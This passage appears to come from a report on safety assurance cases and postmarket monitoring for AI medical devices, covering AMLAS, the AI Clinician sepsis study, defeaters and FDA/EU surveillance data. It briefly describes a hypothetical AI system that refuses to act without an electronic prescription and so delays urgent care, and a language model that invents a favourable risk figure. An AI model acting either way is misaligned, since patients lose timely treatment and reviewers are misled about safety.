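  - Claim 2c: The 30-minute reminder at least halves that harm. Evidence: the advisers' opinion, and a test in which the reminder appeared on time.
  - Assumption: The hospital's patients and scanners resemble those in the study.
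- Claim 3: The risk from flags on the wrong patient's scan is within its limit.
- Claim 4: The risk from doctors who take a missing flag as an all-clear is within its limit.
- Claim 5: The list contains every significant hazard.
- Claim 6: The benefits outweigh the risks that remain.

Only Claim 2 reaches the evidence here. A full case would develop the other claims in the same way.

Device makers often draw a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Claims go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms, evidence in circles, context in boxes with rounded ends, and assumptions in ovals marked "A". Lines connect each claim to whatever supports it, and a small diamond marks a claim that still needs support. The diagram makes gaps easy to find, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is, because a large trial and a guess are both drawn as circles.

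A step in an assurance case is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever the statements supporting it are true, and inductive if those statements only make the conclusion more likely.

| Step | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claims 2 to 6 support Claim 1 | Deductive | Together they meet the definition of "acceptably safe" |
| Claims 2a, 2b and 2c support Claim 2 | Deductive | 10 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1 |
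| The study supports Claim 2a | Inductive | The next 10,000 scans may bring more misses |
| The advisers' opinion supports Claim 2b | Inductive | The advisers may be wrong |
| The opinion and the test support Claim 2c | Inductive | Radiologists may dismiss the reminder |

The deductive steps are valid, so any doubt about Claim 2 is about how well the evidence supports its lowest-level claims. Setting the argument out this way also exposes a weakness. The study's confidence interval allows for about 18 missed bleeds per 10,000 scans. Using 18 in the calculation instead of 10 gives 1.8 seriously harmed patients, well above the limit. A reviewer could easily overlook this if the study and the limit were in separate documents. The maker now has to collect more scans with bleeds, improve the software or defend a higher limit.

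### How the method reached medicine

Safety cases entered American device regulation through infusion pumps. The FDA had received many reports of injuries and recalls involving software errors, failed alarms, broken parts, and doses that were too large or too small. Some manufacturers reported the cause as "unknown", but later analyses traced many of these problems to the pumps' design.

FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that makers of new or modified pumps include a safety assurance case in their 510(k) application. The agency tried out the idea before finishing the guidance, according to *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a document supporting its request to collect this information.

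The maker has to argue that it has "adequately addressed" four hazards: delivery errors, the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shocks. The maker looks for causes in the pump's hardware, software, surroundings and users. For example, a nurse might not hear an alarm over background noise. The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, which corresponds to Claim 5 above. Its reviewers then check the case against reports from pumps already in use.

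The assurance case adds a direct argument about the pump's own hazards to the usual 510(k) comparison, although the official finding is still substantial equivalence. The guidance isn't binding and covers only infusion pumps, so the maker of the bleed-flagging software could apply without an assurance case.

In Germany, the technical specification VDE Spec 90025 uses a simplified form of assurance case for the risk files that makers submit to notified bodies. *A Farewell to Harms* (Gorczyca, Arndt and colleagues, 2024) describes software that checks these files automatically. It can find a risk that has no control, which could save a round of review, but it cannot judge whether half a millimetre of insulation is enough to prevent an electric shock. For the bleed-flagging software, the checker could confirm that the file lists a reminder, but not that the reminder helps anyone.

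### AMLAS, a method for the trained model

None of this explains how to argue about a component that engineers have trained instead of programmed. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for that, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out in six stages. Applied to the bleed-flagging software, they are:

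1. Scoping. The maker starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and decides what the model must contribute. If the radiologist and the reminder catch many missed bleeds, the model can miss a few more.
2. Safety requirements. The maker turns that contribution into something testable, such as a sensitivity of at least 95% on every type of scanner.
3. Data. The maker sets requirements for how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and keeps the data for the final check separate. If only 20 of the 200 bleeds come from mobile scanners, the data may not be balanced enough.
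4. Learning. The developers train the model, test it and record their trade-offs, such as where they set the threshold for a flag.
5. Verification. The maker checks every safety requirement by testing or formal proof, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment. The maker connects the model to the rest of the product and tests it in realistic situations, such as a night when one radiologist covers three hospitals.

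At the end of each stage, the maker fills in a template argument, and the six arguments together form the safety case for the model. If a problem appears at a later stage, the maker goes back to an earlier stage.

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given and records their correctness as an assumption. If the maker never considered that a tired doctor might treat a missing flag as an all-clear, the maker could follow all six stages perfectly and still have no requirement that addresses this risk. The maker must therefore justify the system's safety requirements in a wider assurance case.

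Manufacturers do not necessarily start from hazards. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops with two manufacturers, one whose software reads mammograms and one whose software predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care. Both agreed in principle with starting from the whole system, but in practice they set accuracy targets and inferred from them that the model was safe. The mammogram company said it was difficult to separate better performance from better safety. Two companies are a tiny sample, but they were already deploying their products or ready to do so.

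In response to such gaps, England's health service published a supplement for medical products, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. It warns that high performance is not the same as safe performance, particularly for rare conditions. Suppose that 4 of the 200 bleeds in the study were of a rare and dangerous kind. Software that missed all four but found every other bleed would have a sensitivity of 98%, higher than the actual software's.

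The supplement also lists tasks that clinicians should take part in, such as describing how patients move through the hospital, judging whether the data are suitable, and testing the installed product. The maker and the hospital should agree who monitors the model and who manages changes to it. If a maker says it can monitor the model without the hospital, NHS Digital recommends asking for clear evidence.

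### What the BIG argument adds

AMLAS covers one component. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument places that component inside an assurance case for the whole system and its effects on people. Its four linked parts cover ethics, the system, general-purpose models, and models trained for one purpose. AMLAS supplies the last part.

The ethics part uses four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Justice links the other three, because the maker has to show that benefits and remaining risks are shared fairly among everyone affected and that no group bears risks without any benefit.

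The BIG argument would change the case for the bleed-flagging software. A patient with a burst artery in the abdomen may wait longer because the software has moved wrongly flagged head scans to the front of the queue. That patient bears a risk from the software without benefiting from it. A maker that considers only total harm might accept this because the total is small. Under the BIG argument, the maker must either justify the arrangement to those patients or their representatives, or change it, for instance by letting doctors mark other scans as urgent.

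The system part concerns how people actually work. Habli and colleagues give the example of drug infusions in intensive care. The written procedure requires a prescription first, but in an emergency a nurse may start the infusion on a doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription later. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but delay urgent treatment. The maker also has to argue that the system stays safe when it is used outside its stated context.

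The part on general-purpose models covers products built on models such as large language models. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. This works best for dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It cannot show that a chatbot gives safe advice about headaches, because whether the advice is safe depends on who asks and what they do next. Habli and colleagues therefore link this part to the arguments about the system and its purpose, so that a device maker cannot rely on the model developer's case alone.

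The BIG argument is still a template. Its examples include a robot that helps people dress, a satellite that detects wildfires, and a system for treating sepsis, but each illustrates only one part of the argument. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny. They call for case studies of real systems.

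### The AI Clinician as a worked case

One of the few detailed medical examples concerns the AI Clinician, the experimental system for dosing fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in sepsis. It learned from hospital records by reinforcement learning, which searches for the decisions with the highest expected reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not.

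*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to this system. The researchers consulted clinical experts and the medical literature to define four hazards, each a case of giving far too much or too little treatment. They searched 984,269 decision points in intensive care records. The table shows how often each dangerous situation arose and how often clinicians made the choice the researchers had labelled unsafe.

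| Unsafe choice | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

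Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices in total, or about 2.2% of all decisions. The rows add up to more than this, presumably because some decisions fall under more than one hazard. Given the same patients, the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 unsafe choices. The difference on the third hazard in the table could have been due to chance, but the AI Clinician did significantly better than clinicians on three other hazards.

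Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a changed reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a decision matched one of the four hazards. They found this amount by trial and error. The retrained model made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original model.

Festor and colleagues also estimated each policy's overall performance, on a scale where the clinicians scored 0. The original model scored 99.5 and the retrained one 90. Some drop was inevitable because the retrained model's score includes the new penalties. They conclude that the model became safer without losing much performance, but the estimate comes from old records and depends on the reward they chose.

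The study turns a clinician's worry ("don't leave low blood pressure untreated") into a requirement that engineers can measure, and shows that retraining made these four hazards less frequent. This supports a claim that retraining mitigated the hazards, but not that the AI Clinician is safe or even that it now avoids them, since nearly 19,000 unsafe choices remain.

Even the claim about four hazards depends on disputed definitions. Doctors have no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues tried a range of thresholds in their first comparison, which partly addresses this. But some patients need unusually high blood pressure, for example after certain brain injuries, so a choice labelled unsafe may have been right. Some records probably came from dying patients whose doctors had deliberately stopped treatment. Both problems would make the clinicians' decisions look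 less safe than they were.

The data were also retrospective. No patient received a dose because the AI Clinician recommended it, and the researchers did not assess whether the choices they called safe led to better outcomes. They penalised the model for the same four scenarios they later used to judge it, and they counted the unsafe choices in the training data. The model would probably do better on those scenarios as a result, but that does not show how safe it is in others.

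A test limited to the four hazards that Festor and colleagues chose would not measure abrupt changes in the vasopressor dose, which can send blood pressure dangerously up or down. In related work on sepsis that Habli and colleagues describe, a reinforcement learning model recommended large changes between consecutive doses in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers penalised such changes, gave the model information about the change in dose and retrained it. This cut the figure to 8%, still nearly three times the clinicians' rate.

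Later work on the AI Clinician addressed a different part of the case. For example, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues ran an experiment to measure how much the system's advice sways doctors. Habli and colleagues had argued in 2020 that nobody can assure such a system in isolation, because the doctor who decides whether to follow its advice is part of what needs assuring. A full case would need evidence about the doctor and the software working together on real patients.

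### Looking for reasons to doubt

A defeater is a reason to doubt a particular step in an assurance case. Some defeaters are evidence against a claim. For Claim 2a, this could be a hospital's records showing 16 missed bleeds per 10,000 scans. Others are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the radiologists who labelled the study's scans had overlooked faint bleeds, Claim 2a might still be true, but the study would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

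Hawkins wants makers to look for defeaters each time they add a level to the argument, instead of leaving this to a reviewer at the end. His example is an insulin pump whose maker has listed three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the list is incomplete. The maker adds allergic reactions to the list and adds a claim to the argument that it has dealt with them. In the bleed-flagging case, the patient with the burst artery similarly undermines Claim 5.

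A maker can sometimes answer a defeater without changing the device, by showing that the doubt is mistaken. In Hawkins's example, the doubt is that users might modify the pump, and tests show that it is tamper-proof. Other doubts concern what happens after the sale, such as whether radiologists will dismiss the reminder. For these, the maker needs an argument about how the hospital will operate the device, supported by training records and audits that do not exist yet. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of defeaters even after the maker has answered them, so that readers can see which doubts it considered.

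Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby build the search for defeaters into a stricter method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They allow only five kinds of building block for an argument and want its steps to be deductive wherever possible. If a step isn't deductive, the maker must usually add a "side claim" that closes the gap. Claim 5 is the side claim in the bleed-flagging case. Without it, dealing with every listed hazard would not show that the maker had dealt with all the hazards.

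The aim is an "indefeasible" case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, quotes the standard for this as confidence that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". Minor doubts can stay unresolved if the maker records them and somebody accepts them, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains. An indefeasible case can still turn out to be wrong, because there may be doubts that nobody has thought of. It shows that the maker knows of no good reason to reject the device, which is useful evidence only if people have searched hard for one.

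### Can confidence be a number?

A regulator might want to know how strong a case is, and one proposal is to count defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. If the maker has identified ten and resolved eight, the score is written 8|10. The score is easy to calculate but treats all doubts as equal. A maker could raise it to 98|100 by adding and resolving 90 trivial doubts while the two serious ones remained unresolved.

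Other methods assign a probability to each claim and calculate the confidence in the conclusion. Suppose that a reviewer is 95% confident in each of Claims 2 to 6. Claim 1 requires all five to be true. If the five doubts are independent, the confidence in Claim 1 is:

0.95⁵ = 77%

The probability that all the claims are true is 75% if no two of them can be false together, and 95% if they are all true or all false together. In a larger case, with 100 claims at 99% each, it could be anything from 0% to 99%, depending on how the doubts are related, which usually nobody knows. It is also hard to see what would justify an input such as 95% for Claim 5, the claim that no significant hazard is missing.

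Graydon and Holloway examined the published methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when used by practising safety engineers. The proposals usually contained one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study.

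Bloomfield and Rushby expect that these criticisms do not apply to Assurance 2.0, because it checks whether the argument is sound before attaching probabilities. But according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, they also accept that the absolute values mean little for claims high up in the argument, and that people should use them only for comparisons. So they disagree with the critics less than it first appears. A maker could use such figures to decide whether a larger study or a better test of the reminder would strengthen its case more, but a regulator should not clear a device because its case scored 92%.

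### Do assurance cases make anything safer?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argues that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that a device is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. For example, the maker of the bleed-flagging software might ask its advisers whether the reminder should help, but never visit a hospital where staff ignore similar reminders. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

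The main reply is to search for defeaters. This probably helps, but developers who do the searching have the same incentives as before and may choose doubts they already know how to answer. The search would be more effective if the regulator or the hospital chose who did it and rewarded them for finding serious defeaters.

A second criticism is that people write safety cases instead of doing safety work. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as Hawkins recounts. The safety case contained many errors and missed the key dangers.

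Critics and supporters of safety cases draw different lessons from Haddon-Cave's review of an aircraft accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins points out that Haddon-Cave also thought the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper care. Both can be right, because a bad safety case can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for danger, and a good one can reveal a danger in time. The important question for policy is how often companies write good ones, and a single accident can't answer it.

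Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticism, such as the claim that companies only ever write safety cases after they have finished the design. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also note that researchers have not established whether most other safety activities work or are worth their cost. This is a fair objection to singling out assurance cases, but it is no reason to believe that assurance cases reduce harm.

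There is little direct evidence that assurance cases work. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, acknowledge that industries have adopted it because it seems sensible, not because of conclusive evidence. It would be hard to isolate the effect of assurance cases by comparing infusion pump injuries before and after 2014, because the same guidance also covers testing, labelling and factory inspections. A more practical experiment would be to plant several serious flaws in a device file, give it to one group of reviewers with an assurance case and to another without, and count how many flaws each group found. This would measure whether the argument helps reviewers notice problems, but not whether fewer patients come to harm.

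### Safety arguments written by language models

Writing an assurance case takes a lot of skilled work, so many researchers have tried to automate parts of it. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler et al., 2026) reviewed 90 papers on using language models in safety engineering, 14 of them about assurance cases and defeaters. The models quickly produced useful lists of possible hazards, causes and controls, but they missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, relied on unstated assumptions and suggested weak controls. Few of the papers dealt directly with medical devices.

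An invented risk estimate may be more dangerous for a device maker than a badly written paragraph. Suppose a language model fills in Claim 2b and states that delay harms one in twenty patients instead of one in five. The calculated risk would fall to a quarter of its previous value, well within the limit, without any new evidence about patients. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore propose that every generated item include a link to its source, a list of its assumptions and a record of the expert who accepted it. They would not let the model decide whether a device is safe. They have outlined how to evaluate this framework but have not yet reported results.

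Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, are more sceptical. They found 14 works on these uses, eight of which tried to measure whether the LLMs did the job well. In one, researchers asked a model to find defeaters for 58 statements in a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and the model completely identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found. But the argument had been published before the model's training ended, so the model may have been repeating its training data. Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody had shown the tools work for full safety arguments.

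Those experiments used models that are now out of date, and current ones would probably find more defeaters. Graydon and Lehman also argue that thinking is the hard part of writing an assurance case, and that automation can tempt engineers to skip it. This objection applies however good the models are. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, similarly suggests that people may write good cases because they struggle with them. An engineer who has to write down why the reminder halves the harm may realise that nobody knows whether it does. If a language model writes a fluent paragraph instead, the engineer may approve it without realising this.

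It is probably safer to have a model look for flaws in an argument than write one, because a mistaken objection takes a reviewer a few minutes to deal with, while a mistaken reassurance may harm a patient. Researchers are also trying to automate the assessment of these objections, as the title of *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) indicates. A maker that uses such tools should not treat an empty list of objections as evidence for its case unless it has tested whether the model finds serious flaws planted on purpose.

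## Does the safety claim stay true after release?

The maker of the bleed-flagging software finishes its assurance case before selling the product, but several claims in the case depend on things that keep changing after the sale. Suppose a hospital installs the software and it misses 5% of bleeds, as in the study. Two years later, the same software might miss 10% because the hospital has bought different scanners or does more of its scans on mobile ones. This is a gradual form of distribution shift.

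The way staff use the software can also change. In the first month, a careful radiologist may read every unflagged scan within the hour. After a year of finding a bleed in about 1 unflagged scan in 880, the same radiologist may leave them until the end of the shift. The software still misses 5% of bleeds, but each miss then causes a longer delay, so the advisers' estimate that delay seriously harms one in five patients with a missed bleed may now be too low.

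The maker can also change the software itself. A retrained model may find more bleeds overall and fewer of one particular kind.

Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, describe American device rules as built for products that do not change. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues that testing AI before release is still necessary but not enough, because some failures are irregular or build up slowly as the data change.

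### Monitoring duties in the US, the EU and Britain

American law mostly requires companies to report events. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer must tell the FDA when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions.

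No general US rule requires companies to measure their software's accuracy after release. The FDA can order a study of a particular device. In autumn 2025, it asked for ideas on how to detect and correct changes in performance (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). The American Hospital Association replied on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations (*AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). According to 24x7, the association wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address the lack of resources at rural and safety-net hospitals, which would find monitoring hardest to afford.

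European law asks for more. Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025), in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, set out the duties. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must actively and systematically collect data on how its device performs and use them to update its risk file. It must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and look for trends in minor ones. The AI Act adds a monitoring system specifically for AI, and makes hospitals watch the outputs and keep the software's logs for at least six months. (These are among the duties that the European Commission has proposed postponing.)

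Great Britain tightened its rules on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers now need a written surveillance plan for each device. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died.

The European duty comes closer to supporting the weak claim, since a company that only waits for complaints can't know whether its device's miss rate is still 5%. But the regulation doesn't specify how many cases to check or how large a decline the checks should be able to detect. Many users also don't know about the duty. In a survey that Cuocolo and colleagues cite, only 29% of radiologists who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the rules on devices and surveillance.

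Cuocolo and colleagues asked 14 experts to agree on recommendations. The panel wanted hospitals to collect the data through dedicated staff and partly automated systems instead of relying on individual doctors to submit them voluntarily. It also wanted makers to display the device's original accuracy, with its confidence interval, next to the current figures and to review the data with users every 6 to 12 months.

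### Why incident reports miss a rising error rate

Incident reporting depends on someone noticing that something went wrong and suspecting the device. This works well when a failure is obvious. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for monitoring patients' heart rates that had only two reports against it, both for failing to send emergency alerts to the right people. Those two reports are enough to justify an investigation, and nobody had to list the hazard in advance.

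A missed bleed is much less obvious. The software displays nothing, the radiologist finds the bleed an hour later, and the patient does badly, as many patients with brain bleeds do. Even a doctor who checks the log and sees that the software missed the bleed may not report the miss, because the maker said that the software misses 5% of bleeds. A single miss can't show whether the actual rate is 5% or 10%.

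If the miss rate doubles at a hospital with 100 bleeds a year, the software will miss five more bleeds each year. The maker estimates that delay would seriously harm one in five of those patients and that the reminder halves that risk, so one extra patient would be seriously harmed every two years. If staff connect one in ten of these injuries with the software, the hospital will send one extra report about every 20 years.

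Babic and colleagues give a more general version of the problem. If a device tells a patient that there is an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device hasn't necessarily malfunctioned. But if it gives 100 patients the same 80% and only 30 are ill, its estimates are badly wrong, and this can't be seen in any one patient's report. They also describe triage software that doctors find useless and ignore. Because the software injures no one, nobody has a reason to write to the manufacturer.

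The nonprofit ECRI, which has run a channel for reporting device problems since 1972, extended it in August 2026 to cover AI errors. It also surveyed 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output at all. The sample is small, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, but the share who were unsure suggests that many errors would go unreported even if everyone reported what they noticed.

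### How many bleeds it takes to notice

In performance monitoring, the hospital compares the software's output for every scan with a diagnosis confirmed later and counts the misses, whether or not anyone suspects an error.

How long this takes depends on the number of bleeds. Suppose the maker wants to notice if the miss rate rises from 5% to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the rate has doubled. These choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.84 standard deviations on a bell curve, and the usual approximation gives the number of bleeds:

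n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150

In 150 bleeds, the software should miss 7 or 8 if nothing has changed and 15 if the rate has doubled. The maker sounds the alarm at 12. (Because misses come in whole numbers, the true chances are about 7% for a false alarm and 83% for a real one.)

A hospital with 100 bleeds a year needs 18 months to collect 150, but twenty such hospitals pooling their data need 27 days. To detect a smaller change, such as a rise from 5% to 6%, the maker needs about 3,100 bleeds, which would take 31 years at one hospital and about 19 months at twenty.

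These figures also show that six months of logs, the minimum under the AI Act, are too few for a single hospital. The logs would cover about 50 bleeds. With a similar false-alarm rate, a test on that many has less than a 40% chance of detecting that the miss rate has doubled.

Pooling data can hide a problem at a single hospital. If the miss rate doubles at only one of the twenty hospitals, the pooled rate rises from 5% to 5.25%. Detecting that rise would take about 48,000 bleeds, or 24 years. The hospitals should therefore pool their data and also examine each site separately, and accept that a local problem will take a long time to detect.

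The calculation assumes one test at the end. A maker that recalculates after every bleed and stops at the first bad result will raise many more false alarms. A common solution is a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total. Each missed bleed adds 0.69 (the logarithm of 10% divided by 5%). Each detected bleed subtracts 0.05 (the logarithm of 90% divided by 95% is about -0.05), but the total never goes below zero. If the maker sets the alarm at 3, five misses close together will trigger it, while five spread over a hundred bleeds usually won't.

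All of this requires knowing which scans showed a bleed. The radiologist's report is the obvious source, but the radiologist misses some of the same bleeds as the software. Suppose the software misses 10 of 200 bleeds, and the radiologist misses 4 of those 10 and 16 of the other 190, the figures used earlier for a radiologist who misses 10% overall. The reports then confirm only 180 bleeds, of which the software missed 6. The hospital would measure a miss rate of 3.3% instead of 5%, and would need about 215 confirmed bleeds instead of 150 to notice a doubling.

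An expert could re-read a random sample of the scans that both the device and the radiologist called normal, but this is slow work. The device misses about one bleed per 1,000 scans it leaves unflagged, and the radiologist has already caught some of those.

### When the truth is late or missing

For some devices, nobody learns for years whether an output was correct. If software that reads mammograms misses a cancer, the cancer may show up at the next screening or never. The hospital can still monitor the device's inputs and outputs.

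Monitoring a device's outputs works well for detecting some faults. The bleed-flagging software flags 11.7% of scans. If its specificity falls from 90% to 85%, it will flag 16.6%, and a hospital with 5,000 head scans a year should notice within about three weeks.

Monitoring the flag rate is a very poor way to detect an increase in missed bleeds. If the miss rate doubles, the software flags 1,160 scans in 10,000 instead of 1,170. Reliably detecting this drop would take about 640,000 scans, or more than a century at the same hospital. A steady flag rate is therefore almost no evidence that the software is still finding bleeds as well as before.

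Monitoring the inputs can give an earlier warning. The hospital can count how many scans come from mobile machines, or measure how noisy the images are, and notice a change within days. But it won't know whether the change matters, since a new scanner may produce images that look different and are just as easy to classify. Predictions can also get worse while the inputs look the same, if the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease changes. Babic and colleagues distinguish this from a change in the characteristics themselves.

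A device that predicts future events also appears to perform worse the better staff respond to its warnings. If a sepsis alarm prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the hospital's records will count a useful alarm as a false one. This problem doesn't affect the bleed-flagging software, because a bleed is on the scan whatever the doctor does next.

Written reports are harder to check than flags. The FDA has given Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates computer-written radiology reports across a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Such a jury could read far more reports than any team of radiologists. But if its models tend to miss the same findings as the model that wrote the report, it will underestimate the error rate, however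 many examinations it covers. Someone still has to compare a sample of its verdicts with the scans.

### What the FDA's databases contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, to 823 cleared AI-enabled devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. These counts don't show that the two products are the worst, because they may have more users or manufacturers who report more diligently. MAUDE doesn't record how often anybody uses a device, so nobody can calculate the rate of reports per use.

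The reports often lack basic facts, and more often for AI-enabled devices than for others.

| Missing from the report | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The location matters most here because without it, a researcher can't tell whether ten reports come from ten hospitals or from one with an unusual scanner.

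A report also contains little information about cause. Both deaths in the sample were of people who used the glucose meter, and in each case the report either describes the death as unrelated to the device or gives no indication that the device was involved. In another case, a patient got a negative result from software that assesses blood flow to the heart, then later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The company found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues distinguish a death during the use of a device from a death due to the device, and both from a death due to its AI component. Only an investigation can tell these apart, and most reports don't include one that outsiders can check.

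In February 2026, Reuters reported on a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The reports were unconfirmed, and the company that now owns the product denied that there was credible evidence of a causal link. The increase justifies an investigation. It could be due to the AI, more operations, or a greater willingness among surgeons and lawyers to report problems. A first step would be to count the operations in each period, but the public database doesn't allow this.

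### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence than a report because the company has usually accepted that something needs fixing. In the US, "recall" covers corrections such as software patches as well as removing a product from hospitals.

A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises the results. Sixty devices had 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That percentage may overstate how early recalls tend to happen, because many of the devices were new, and any recall of a device that has been on sale for only a year must fall within that year.

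Among the recalled devices in the study, 40% of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% from established public companies and 97% from smaller public ones (Healthcare Brew, 2025). Determining whether validation prevents recalls would also require data on devices that were not recalled.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers recalls of 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them, half of those within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a published clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those where this information was missing.

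Other differences between the devices may explain much of that threefold gap. For example, companies recalled 12% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2% of software-only products. After adjusting for such factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no warning signs had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it did not. The uncertainty around each estimate is several times larger than the difference between them. The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that clinical testing prevents recalls.

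Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that companies had published in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. Someone relying on these public records would therefore have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices. Problems with how people used the device were also among the most common problems with recalled products.

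### The ECRI contract

In December 2026 the United States had no central system for tracking how AI-enabled devices perform in hospitals, and radiologists had begun to build their own. The American College of Radiology's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* describes Assess-AI, a national registry that evaluates the results of AI models at participating practices. One of the college's officers said it was up to radiologists to check accuracy because the FDA had not developed such surveillance.

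On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will form an advisory group of American hospitals, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluations. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028.

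Two weeks earlier, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work more modestly, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He spoke of developing a framework for evaluating devices with the hospitals' help, but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

Twelve months may be long enough to detect common problems. In that time, a single hospital with 100 bleeds a year has roughly a two in three chance of detecting that its bleed-flagging software's miss rate has doubled. The chance is much better if several hospitals use the same product. But the FDA's list has more than 1,600 devices, and ECRI can follow only those that its hospitals use. Hospitals that volunteer are also likely to be monitoring their software carefully already, while a device may perform worst at a small hospital that has nobody to collect the data.

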